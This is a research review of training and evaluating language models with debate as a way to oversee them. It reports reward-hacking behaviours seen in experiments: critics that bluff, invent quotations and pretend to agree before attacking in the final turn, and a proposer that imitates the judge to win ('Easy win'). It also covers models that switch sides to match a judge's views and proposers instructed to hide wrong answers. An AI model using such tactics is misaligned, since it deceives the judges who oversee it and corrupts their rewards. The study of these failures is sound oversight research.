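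The debater could read the story and wrote one argument for each answer. It wrote each argument without seeing the opposing one and couldn't reply to it, although it could try to anticipate objections. In earlier attempts at Anthropic, models had often failed to respond to their opponents and had been too incoherent to sustain several rounds of debate. Radhakrishnan thought single statements would keep many of the benefits of debate.

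Debaters had to mark their quotations, and a program labelled each one verified or unverified after comparing it with the story. The judge had instructions to trust only verified quotations. Debaters could quote as much as they liked, and the amount they quoted stayed roughly constant during training.

The check was strict about wording, but it could confirm only that a quotation was in the story, not that it meant what the debater claimed. One published transcript shows both drawbacks. The question is whether a character called Dan takes his companion Blote to a time-machine factory or a prison. The right answer is the prison, and the best evidence for it was a passage about a barred door and a place "where they do time". The program labelled this passage unverified, perhaps because the debater had made a small copying error. The argument for the factory used only verified quotations, in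 which Dan talks about a company called Time, Incorporated and Blote believes he has arrived at an assembly area.

Before starting compute-intensive training runs, Radhakrishnan tried best-of-N sampling, in which a debater chooses from several arguments. The competing argument was a dummy that only named the other answer, which saved computation. Debaters that chose from more arguments won more debates, which suggested that training could also make them more persuasive.

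### The training loop

All the models started from fine-tuned versions of Claude 2. The full loop works like this.

1. The program draws a training question, and one debater model writes an argument for each answer.
2. The judge reads the question, the answers and both arguments. It gives each answer a logit, a raw score from which the model's probabilities follow.
3. The reward for the argument for A is A's logit minus B's. The argument for B receives the same number with the opposite sign.
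4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm makes the winning kind of argument more likely and the losing kind less likely.
5. In a random share of the debates, the judge also trains to name the correct answer after reading the arguments.
6. In the same debates, a "blind" judge trains to name the correct answer from the question and the two choices alone.

Only steps 5 and 6 use the answer key. The debater gets no information about which of its arguments was for the right answer, so its training favors the truth only if the truth is easier to argue for in front of this judge. At first Radhakrishnan also added a reward from a preference model, which predicts how people would rate a text, but the results were similar without it.

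If the judge considers only A and B, the difference between the logits is the natural logarithm of the odds. A judge who is 75% sure of A gives A's defender a reward of ln 3, or about 1.1, and B's defender −1.1. At 50–50 both get zero. Raising the judge's confidence from 50% to 90% adds 2.2 to the reward, and raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. A debater therefore gains about as much by making a convinced judge almost certain as by winning over an undecided one. This fits poorly with the agenda's aim of cautious verdicts, because it rewards debaters for making the judge overconfident. Training the judge on correct answers works against this, but only where correct answers are available.

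### What changed in fifty steps

| Training step | Judge that reads the arguments | Blind judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% | 5.9 points |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% | 8.7 points |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% | 10.7 points |

These are accuracies on the 500 test questions, averaged over debaters of different strengths, with both sides always equally strong. The blind judge does much better than the 50% expected from random guessing, so many answers must be guessable from the wording. The judge that reads the arguments makes about 18% fewer errors than the blind judge at step 0 and about 32% fewer at step 50. Training did not improve the blind judge's accuracy on the test questions, which suggests that the other judge improved by learning to read arguments rather than to guess.

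The gain of 4.6 points is about 23 more correct answers out of 500. With that many questions, chance alone easily moves accuracy by two points either way, so the improvement is probably real but not certain. Some of it might also come from the judge's familiarity with the stories. Several QuALITY questions can be about the same story, and Radhakrishnan picked the test questions at random, so the judge's training may have included quotations from some of the test stories.

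Optimization also raised the debaters' strength by about 100 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means an optimized debater should beat an unoptimized one about 64% of the time. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which model had written them, and thought the debater was getting better at finding evidence. A reader of the update asked whether the debaters had started to trick the judge with text that people can't understand. Radhakrishnan had seen no such text, but pointed out that longer training could still produce it.

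The runs did not clearly show the effect that matters most for debate. If stronger debaters make the truth easier to see, a judge should be more accurate when both debaters are strong than when both are weak. Radhakrishnan found no strong trend of this kind at any stage of the judge's training, and thought the models were probably not capable enough yet. That may be right, but the result would be the same if the judge didn't benefit from better arguments.

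The judge became considerably less accurate when the stronger debater defended the wrong answer, although the judge from step 50 was less affected than earlier ones. Even in self-play, one side may be more persuasive on some questions, because the same model may be better at defending attractive falsehoods than complicated truths.

### Three features tested and three left out

The experiments tested assigned answers, a trained judge and self-play, but barely tested the rest of the agenda. The "whole transcript" consisted of two short essays, so there was no dialogue in which norms could develop. The judge had to choose A or B, so no debate could end undecided. No people judged the debates, and the trained judge asked no questions, although Bowman's version of the agenda includes the judge in the conversation. The experiments were closer in form to the single-turn debates of Parrish and colleagues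 than to the open-ended exchange that Bowman and Lanham had in mind.

Radhakrishnan compared debate only with blind judges, so the comparison doesn't show how much the arguments contributed. A judge that saw the same quotations without the arguments might have done just as well. Parrish and colleagues found that human judges did just as well without the arguments, although those judges could also search the story.

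### A warmer and a cooler reading

Radhakrishnan concluded that the protocol "shows promise, in a simple and constrained setting", and that this was enough for Anthropic to continue with other parts of its research on adversarial oversight. Bowman was more confident in the December talk, saying that the protocol "basically works", though this remark also took into account the NYU experiments on human debaters. Bowman was encouraged that verdicts became more accurate even as the dishonest debater also became more persuasive.

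Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) interpreted the same experiments differently in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They wrote that earlier attempts to train models for debate had failed to show significant gains in accuracy, and they cited only Radhakrishnan's.

The two readings concern different effects. The rise from 73.1% to 77.7% occurred across three stages of a judge that was learning from an answer key. Arnesen and colleagues asked whether a judge that learns nothing new becomes more accurate because the debaters get better, and on this Radhakrishnan also reported no clear effect. Their question matters more for the purpose of debate, because no key exists for questions that people can't answer, so any improvement has to come from the debaters. Bowman's remark about the dishonest debater doesn't quite address this, since the judge was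 improving at the same time and could have caused the whole gain.

Arnesen and colleagues did find such an effect, a gain of 4 percentage points with a judge trained beforehand and then kept fixed. They also found that judges did just as well with one statement from each side as with two. Radhakrishnan's decision to leave out rebuttals may therefore have made little difference with the models of that time. The finding is still discouraging for debate, because Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the idea that an opponent can refute a lie.

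### After 2023

Radhakrishnan wanted to continue with more varied tasks, human judges and models that deliberately try to defeat the oversight. Bowman planned a harder test with GPQA, a set of questions written by people with PhD-level training in biology, chemistry or physics. Experts in other fields do poorly on them even with half an hour and a search engine, so a judge would have to depend on the debaters. GPT-4 with search got only 39% right, and Bowman decided that such debates would have to wait for better models. Michael reported that by late 2024 a team at DeepMind had tried GPQA and similar tests with a weaker AI judge, without positive results.

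Michael also pointed out that experiments had shown debate could make a supervisor more accurate, but had not yet shown that it could train models to give more accurate answers themselves, which is the method's purpose. Radhakrishnan's runs could not have shown this, because the debater never chose an answer.

In its work with Arnesen, the NYU group kept the assigned answers and the single transcript, but gave the debaters two fixed turns and finished training the judge before training the debaters. This is simpler than training both at once and lets researchers see what the debaters contribute. But it drops the most distinctive part of the agenda, the idea that norms develop as the judge and the debaters adapt to each other.

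There is little public evidence of whether Anthropic continued this work. In its 2025 recommendations, the company listed better oversight with the help of AI systems among the problems on which it would like to see more work, but it stated that the list doesn't describe its own projects. As of July 2026, its Alignment Science blog listed no article about training models to debate. Anthropic may have continued the work without publishing it, or published it elsewhere.

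## Setting turns, length limits and rewards for training

Training on a debate game is meant to improve a model's own answers, but the Claude 2 runs could not show whether it does. Later researchers came closer to showing this, first by freezing the judge and then by letting a debater propose its own answer. Their results depend heavily on rules that look minor, such as who speaks last and how many words a critic may use.

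### Assigned answers and a frozen judge

In the 2024 experiments by Arnesen and colleagues, two debaters argued over hard QuALITY questions before a frozen judge. One was assigned the right answer and the other the wrong answer that annotators considered most tempting. Each wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings. The judge, which could not see the story the question was about, read all four speeches, picked an answer and gave its confidence.

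The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Before fine-tuning, it gave overconfident probabilities and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the right answer only half the time. The debaters were copies of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters, then trained by self-play.

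1. The model debates a copy of itself, and the program picks one side to train.
2. Whenever that side has a turn, it writes two speeches, and the debate continues separately from each.
3. The judge reads every finished debate. Its confidence in the trained side's answer is the score.
4. Each speech receives the average score of the debates that grew out of it.
5. Training makes the better speech of each pair more likely, and the push is stronger when the difference in score is larger.

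Rewarding debaters with the judge's confidence worked slightly better than using the logarithm of the odds, which was the reward in the Claude 2 runs. Debaters trained on log odds won 42% of their debates against debaters trained on confidence. One plausible reason is that the confidence reward barely increases when an already convinced judge becomes almost certain.

The trained debater beat the version it started from in 82.5% of their debates. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points. The same kind of training raised the share of verdicts that consultants won from 36% to about 50%, but it did not make the judge more accurate.

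After training, debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story, while consultants seem to have quoted less. In the trained consultants' second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated the first. Debaters who did well with the trained judge also did well with an untrained GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. The consultants apparently learned what worked on one particular judge, which is a mild form of judge hacking.

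Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant came from letting the judge read the evidence for both answers together, and the debaters' replies to each other contributed little. Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge speeches by two consultants, who argued for different answers without seeing each other's speeches. The judge was right 75% of the time, compared with 77% in debates and 68% with a single consultant.

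### Letting the model choose what to defend

A debater with an assigned side gets better at arguing for whatever answer it receives, but its reward does not depend on which answer it would have given. The training studies of 2026 therefore changed the roles so that one debater, the proposer, answers the question and the other, the critic, attacks that answer. The judge then decides whether the answer is right. If the judge accepts it, the proposer's reward goes up and the critic's goes down.

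Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind say they would keep only the proposer's first answer when the model is in use and discard the rest of the debate. They therefore don't mind if the critic lies, as long as its attacks lead to better answers. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the case whatever the truth is.

Debate works less well when both debaters propose answers. A team in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, found that the debaters often came up with essentially the same solution and then either agreed or argued about irrelevant details. Assigning one debater to criticise the other's answer avoids this.

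A debater that chooses its own position could also learn in training to propose what the judge already thinks, a risk that assigned sides remove. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) recorded the opinions of four models on 145 moral and controversial questions. They then described a judge who held the opposite opinion and asked each model which side it wanted to defend. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely changed sides when they knew nothing about the judge. However, they won more debates when they argued for what they believed, which is a reason to let them choose. Mathematics offers little scope for matching the judge's opinions, so the experiments that follow don't test this risk.

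These experiments use questions with known answers, but debate training never uses the answer key. The researchers measure how often the proposer is right. They compare debate with two alternatives: training on the judge's verdict without a critic, and training directly on the true answers. The debates are linear transcripts of two to four turns, and the judge only reads them. Apart from the small attempt to train prover-estimator debate, no published training run seems to have used recursion, cross-examination or judge questioning.

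### A critic that agrees first and attacks last

The MATS team had a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters play both proposer and critic on the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems. The judge was a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters. In the shorter version, the judge decided after the critic spoke once. In the longer version, the proposer replied to the critic and the critic spoke again before the judge decided.

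The proposer's accuracy rose in both versions and ended up between the two reference points, as the team had hoped, but the judge got worse. After about 50 training steps of the longer version, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language, for example saying that the solution fell short of a complete proof. In the longer version, the critic would also say in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, then declare it incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

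The answers improved even though the verdicts deteriorated because the training method compares several solutions to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the average. Suppose the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. The judge rejects most correct solutions, but they still score higher on average than wrong ones, so the proposer still learns to produce them. The proposer would stop learning only if the critic became equally effective against correct and wrong solutions.

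These results come from one run of each version, and the team had put more effort into improving the prompts for debate than those for the version without a critic. When a second copy of the Qwen model was the judge, all the versions did about equally well. That judge could tell correct solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly at the start, so a critic could add little. The judge also began to reject correct solutions, but more slowly.

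### Google DeepMind's runs with Gemini

Kenton and colleagues used more capable models and harder problems, similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both proposer and critic. The judge was a frozen Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The proposer's accuracy started slightly below the judge's own 67% and soon passed it. The judge ruled eight times on each debate. If six verdicts favoured the proposer, the proposer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

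| What the reward came from | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, without a critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers beat training on the judge alone by 4.7 points. Adding a critic gained 2.1 points, or about 45% of that gap. This percentage is imprecise because only one run used the true answers, and the uncertainty in that run alone would allow anything from about a third to two thirds. Kenton and colleagues also treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, which overstates the certainty of the 2.1-point gain.

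Accuracy after the peak matters more. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the judge's rewards kept rising, but with one it levelled off near its best value. A developer who has an answer key can stop training at the peak, but debate is meant for questions without a key, where nobody would notice that the peak had passed.

The proposer without a critic had learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or an opponent. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such remarks. In one published example, a boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. The secretary has typed letter 8 before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The proposer assumed that letter 9 arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first, which gives 2⁷, or 128. The correct answer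 is 704, because the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. The judge accepted the solution, in which the proposer also wrote that the opponent "can't find flaws", although there was no opponent, and later added "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win."

During training, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly just repeated the proposer's steps. In the debates, the critic changed what the judge paid attention to, and the judge worked through both the solution and the objection step by step. The proposer did not develop the habit of impersonation there, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

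Kenton and colleagues also trained on a fifth of the data and found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill. They suggest that the judge makes the same exploitable mistakes on every problem, while mathematical skills apply only to some. If so, even a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could damage a model's behaviour on all the others.

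Training with debate took longer to reach its peak because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. When the team matched proposers against critics from slightly different stages of training, win rates were fairly steady after about 40% of the run, with no clear sign of the endless cycling that Barnes and colleagues had feared for debates with cross-examination.

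### What a word limit prevents, and what it costs

These results required a limit on the length of the critiques. In early runs without one, the critiques grew long, the critic won on almost every problem, and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. The judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. The team then tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, which it enforced with instructions and a penalty for each excess word. Training stayed stable under all three. The limits did not apply to the proposer's solution or to either side's private reasoning.

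A length limit didn't make the critic honest. In most runs it was told to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because its reward was highest when the judge rejected the solution, and this overrode the instructions. A critic told to make the strongest case against the solution ended up behaving the same. Late in training, critics pointed out steps the proposer had skipped, but also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When allowed 150 words, they used more bold type and emphatic language, and sometimes dominated the debate.

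The reward could also override instructions to deceive. The team told some proposers to give wrong answers and hide the mistake. One solution revealed the instruction with the line "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training removed the deceptive behaviour, and these proposers reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. This is a mild test, because deception that comes from a model's own goals may be harder to train away than deception it was told to carry out.

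A hundred words can be enough for a critic to explain one clear mistake in a solution. In one published debate, the proposer had to minimise an expression in three positive numbers. The critic pointed out that at the value the proposer chose, the relevant equation has only one real root instead of the three it needs, and the judge ruled against the solution. But a critic with a hundred words can't explain an error that takes 300, which Kenton and colleagues consider a real drawback. OpenAI's 2019 rules set much tighter limits, but a debater who ran out of room could continue in the next round. A critic with a single turn can't do this, so a length limit is more restrictive in a short debate than in a recursive one.

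The judge is hard to persuade with the truth, and the limit treats only a symptom of that problem. In a separate experiment, the team trained a critic with the answer key and rewarded it for getting the judge to the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong, but it improved slowly. A critic rewarded just for labelling solutions correctly learned to do so reasonably well, so the model could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It had trouble convincing the judge, whose verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from or too hard to change.

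### Another turn for a weaker judge

The number of turns a debate needs seems to depend on the judge. In preliminary tests with the ordinary Flash Lite judge, giving the proposer a rebuttal brought no advantage. The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems alone.

The weakened judge deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and slowest when the proposer could also reply. With the reply, the proposer's accuracy almost matched the accuracy reached with the ordinary judge and only a critic. A developer may therefore be able to compensate for a weaker judge with a longer debate. This is encouraging because future judges will often be weaker than the models they assess.

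The transcripts are less encouraging. In debates with the weakened judge, the critic bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer responded in capital letters with its own accusations. The judge still focused more on the mathematics than it did without the rebuttal, perhaps because the proposer could now deny the invented quotations. Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from rebuttals in debates without training, but their result doesn't establish how rebuttals affect a critic that is learning to bluff.

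### Why the two training studies disagree

The MATS team reports more judge hacking as training went on, while Kenton and colleagues report less. Part of the disagreement disappears when hacking by the critic is separated from hacking by the proposer. In both studies the critic learned to exaggerate. In Kenton and colleagues' study at Google DeepMind, the critic also prevented proposers from passing off wrong answers as right, which more than made up for the harm it did. In the MATS runs, the critic's own hacking stands out.

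Kenton and colleagues attribute the rest to the task. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems it trained on, and they think this is why the MATS team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. If most solutions are correct, a critic that must attack every solution will mostly have to invent flaws. On harder problems, more solutions are wrong, so the critic can often win by finding real flaws.

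Critique length is probably at least as important. A turn of 768 tokens fits several hundred words, and Google DeepMind's own training collapsed when critics could write that freely. The judge's weakness is another likely cause. Google DeepMind's critics bluffed most before the weakened judge, and in the MATS runs the Qwen judge held out longer than the Llama judge. The critic's second turn could also explain part of the difference, since a critic that speaks only once can't pretend to agree first.

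Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time. The cheapest informative test would be to repeat the MATS runs with a limit of 150 words per critique. The team estimated the cost of 100 training steps at about $250.

### Selecting critiques instead of training a critic

If training mainly teaches a critic to exaggerate, a designer might prefer not to train the critic. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, examined this option in 2026, using best-of-N sampling instead of training. Its nested procedure works backward from the end of the debate.

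1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, reads each solution with each critique and gives the probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, the procedure favours the critiques that lower this probability most. This imitates a critic that has trained.
4. It then favours the solutions whose probability stays highest under those critiques. This imitates a proposer that has trained.
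5. The result is how often the selected solution is actually correct.

A version with rebuttals adds 20 replies to every critique. That takes about 52,500 model calls and $500 per question, so the main experiments covered only 28 questions. But this approach lets researchers strengthen one side without changing the other, which is difficult in training because both roles usually share one model.

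An invented example illustrates how a critic can help even if nobody makes it stronger.

| | Judge's probability without a critique | With an average critique | With the most damaging critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| Right solution | 70% | 60% | 55% |

Without a critique, the procedure picks the wrong solution. An average critique reverses the solutions' ranking, and the most damaging critique widens the gap between them without changing which one the procedure picks.

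Arcadia Alignment found roughly this pattern. On programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone lowered their quality, because the judge preferred convincing programs that were wrong. Adding a critic reversed the decline. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the judge alone improved accuracy by about 20 points, and adding a critic helped further. But a critic selected for strength was not detectably better than an ordinary one in any of the three areas tested.

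Small improvements could have gone unnoticed, because stronger selection relies on fewer samples and so makes the estimates noisy where an effect should be largest. Selecting stronger critiques did help on five of the ten programming problems, because these critiques more often gave an input on which the program fails. On another problem, the model could not find such an input, and selection only favoured critiques that sounded better.

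In one published example, the critique selected as strongest led the judge to the right verdict with a false calculation. The program uses a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The critique tests a centre with two neighbours, where the formula gives 6, and claims that the correct value is 4. The formula is indeed wrong for that case, but the correct value is 5. Starting at the centre, the first step always reaches one neighbour, and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. The weak judge was completely convinced and evidently did not catch the error.

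According to a follow-up comment on the study, averaging the judge's opinion over many ordinary critiques greatly improved the choice of solutions. Searching for the most damaging critique added almost nothing, except on programming problems with rebuttals. If this also holds in training, a developer could use computing power for several ordinary critiques per solution and avoid teaching a model to attack.

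In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, by contrast, a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that the critic must train together with the proposer. Both findings could be right. Best-of-N sampling chooses among solutions the model would write anyway, one question at a time. During training, the proposer can discover a trick that works on thousands of questions, and a frozen critic may never expose it. Arcadia Alignment says that its method can't capture tricks that spread across questions, and that a stronger critic may matter only once the proposer has learned to beat the ordinary one.

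Rebuttals improved accuracy on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on proofs in Lean, where the proposer won more often and was right less often. Arcadia Alignment does not explain why. Perhaps a proposer can confidently insist that a lemma exists in Lean's library, and a judge that can't look it up will believe it. Letting the proposer think for longer also worked better than debate on these proofs, but worse than debate on the other tasks. A developer would have the computer check Lean proofs anyway, but rebuttals could also reduce accuracy in other fields where the judge can't verify a reply.

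### Who should have the last word

Turn order affects verdicts even without training. When Carro and colleagues had their four models take alternate turns in 2025, the second debater won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings. It could respond to everything its opponent had said and then had the last word. For this reason, Carro and colleagues used only simultaneous turns in their 2026 experiments, as Arnesen and colleagues had done. In the proposer and critic game, the critic must respond to a solution already given, so it is hard to avoid giving the critic some advantage. Kenton and colleagues partly welcome this, because a solution must then withstand criticism designed for it.

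The MATS team suggests making only the final statements simultaneous. This would stop the critic from tailoring its last speech to the proposer's, but the critic could still save its main objection for that speech, when the proposer can't answer it. The team also suggests a large penalty when the proposer shows that a critique is spurious. On questions without an answer key, the judge would have to decide whether the proposer has shown this, and a judge that believes spurious critiques may also believe a spurious complaint about a valid critique.

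Competitive debating has rules against saving arguments for the end. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), a forum post by a former competitor in American policy debate, recommends two of them. Debaters may not introduce new arguments in the last four speeches, and the side that proposes a change speaks both first and last. The first rule suits the MATS critic. Under it, a critic that begins by calling a solution correct would have no objection to develop in those speeches, and a judge can see that an objection is new without understanding the mathematics. The second rule is riskier. A final reply from the proposer helped Google DeepMind's weakened judge but reduced accuracy on Arcadia Alignment's Lean proofs.

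Former debaters who commented on the post were sceptical. One, a winner of major tournaments, thought that human debating teaches us more about how debate fails than about how to fix it. Competitors learn to do whatever judges reward, including using buzzwords and speaking at about 300 words a minute. The same commenter warned that special roles make a game harder to analyse and might weaken the benefits of self-play. Elasky, who also competed, objected that a side that must present its whole case at the start can only use arguments short enough to write out, which is the restriction that recursion was meant to remove.

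Elasky still saw a use for the ban on late arguments in free-text debates. Debaters would have to make each argument in their first speech or in direct response to something new, and the judge would learn to ignore any others. In recursive debates, a debater could instead give up part of its reward for another round, as Barnes and Christiano had proposed, so that even the last attack could be answered. Simultaneous speeches would also help, although both sides might then hold back their best arguments.

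Elasky also noted that the proposer and critic game does not reward conceding. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the critic may agree with a solution, and both debaters can win. No training run has tested that reward, and rewarding concessions is difficult because a critic that gets as much reward for agreeing as for finding an error can agree without looking for one. In Google DeepMind's preliminary runs, debates that could end in a draw did no better than training without a critic.

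## Checking whether a debate helps its judge

Because training is expensive, an assessor can first test a set of debate rules by having existing models debate questions with known answers and counting how often the judge is right. The judge's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the debates helped. A judge who is right after 80% of debates might have been right on 80% of the questions without reading the debates, or might have accepted every answer from a model that is right 80% of the time.

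### What to compare the verdicts with

A test of whether debate helps should also have the same judge decide without help. Kenton and colleagues (2024) had their judges answer each question directly in separate runs. Carro and colleagues asked each person for an answer before and after the debate. If the judge has to accept or reject a proposed answer, a fair comparison requires that, when deciding without help, the judge sees the question and the answer but no arguments.

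Debate is also usually compared with consultancy. Open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which side to argue, is the harder version for debate to beat, because a judge who always trusts the consultant is right whenever the consultant chooses the correct side.

People find it hard to do better than simply accepting a model's answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer, then spent about 20 minutes on each question researching it online. Half of them also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. They were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, but would have scored 75% by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. The research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong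 answers, often because they had found nothing to contradict those answers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant.

A debate also gives the judge more to read than a consultancy with the same number of rounds, because two models speak instead of one. An assessor can control for this by giving the judge a second consultant, more time, or the quoted evidence without the arguments. Parrish and colleagues found no sign of a benefit from two-turn debates when they compared them with the quoted evidence alone. In the code experiments by Elasky and colleagues, judges still did better with debate than with two independent consultants.

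### A judge who agrees more can look more accurate

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly, and a judge accepts or rejects each answer. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Invented example | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 49 | 9 | 70% | 70% |
| After consultancy | 70 | 27 | 73% | 55% |
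| After debate | 49 | 6 | 73% | 75% |

After consultancy, the judge accepts almost every answer. Most of the answers are right, so consultancy seems to raise accuracy by three points, the same as debate. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, shows the difference between the two. In training, the judge who had heard a consultant would reward 27 of the 30 wrong answers, compared with 6 for the judge who had read a debate.

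Elasky and colleagues use a related measure, macro-F1. The F1 score for "correct" verdicts combines the share of those verdicts that are right with the share of correct answers that the judge identifies. Macro-F1 averages this score with the same score for "incorrect" verdicts. In their example, a judge who always agrees with a model that is right 60.8% of the time has an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

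A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might unfairly favour debate, because it rewards judges for giving both verdicts about equally often, even if they are guessing. Elasky and colleagues checked this for one pair of models on code. Judges who guessed at random, but gave each verdict as often as the real judges did, would have scored 0.498 after debate and 0.487 after consultancy, so this effect explains about one point of the 14-point gap between the two methods. The gap was the same size when measured by balanced accuracy. The objection is still a good reason to publish the counts of both kinds of error, so that readers can calculate whichever measure they trust.

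Counting corrections and new mistakes separately can also change how a result is interpreted. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges with mainstream views finished about 15 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. They switched from a wrong answer to a right one in about 15.5% of sessions in both conditions. The whole difference came from switches from a right answer to a wrong one, which happened in 22.9% of consultancies but only 8.6% of debates.

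The judge's confidence needs a separate measure because a reward may depend on it. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Rahman and colleagues' judges scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than always saying 50%, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse.

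*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) proposes the agent score difference to measure directly whether a debater gains by telling the truth, which none of the measures above does. The assessor has the model argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in another, then compares the rewards. A judge who believes whatever the model says gives the same reward both times, so the difference is zero, however accurate the judge looks when the model is truthful. This measure is the most relevant to training, because a model in training responds to the difference in reward.

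### Nine tasks, three with a hidden text

Until 2024, most of the evidence for debate came from QuALITY. Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions from each of nine tasks and reduced each question to two possible answers. In three tasks, they hid an article from the judge. Five others covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge with nothing hidden, and one combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, all far behind the models of late 2026.

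Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer. When the article was hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, did better with debate than alone, but letting the judge read the article helped more. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, only GPT-3.5 clearly gained from debate (p = 0.037). Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change, while Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was as strong as the debaters, did better alone.

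The kind of asymmetry between debaters and judge explains much of this. Any accurate quotation helps a judge who can't see the article, but a judge who sees everything already has an opinion that the debate has to improve on. Kenton and colleagues also suspected that their judges were at a disadvantage because developers train models to answer questions but rarely to assess debates. This is worth ruling out, since some fine-tuning of the judges on debates might change the result.

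The team then looked at what happens when a debater chooses its side, using only existing debates. It selected those in which a debater's assigned answer matched the answer the same model gave when asked directly, and treated that debater as having chosen. It did the same for consultancies. The model's choice was right on 88% of questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of questions with images.

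In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to accept a wrong choice as a right one. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also more of the right ones. On the tasks with a hidden article, open consultancy produced higher overall accuracy than open debate, because the consultant was right 88% of the time and the judge mostly agreed. These experimental results follow the same pattern as the invented table. Consultancy would be the better choice on those tasks for someone who wants the best answers today, but a developer who wants to avoid rewarding the model's mistakes should prefer debate.

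### A critic who knows better than the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied debates with no hidden information, using models from 2025 and 2026. The critic could agree with the proposer's solution, and a weaker judge accepted or rejected it. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, the 120 abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and, in a June 2026 update, several hundred competition-level mathematics problems. The table gives the judge's macro-F1.

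| Task | Debater / judge | Answer only | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
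| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

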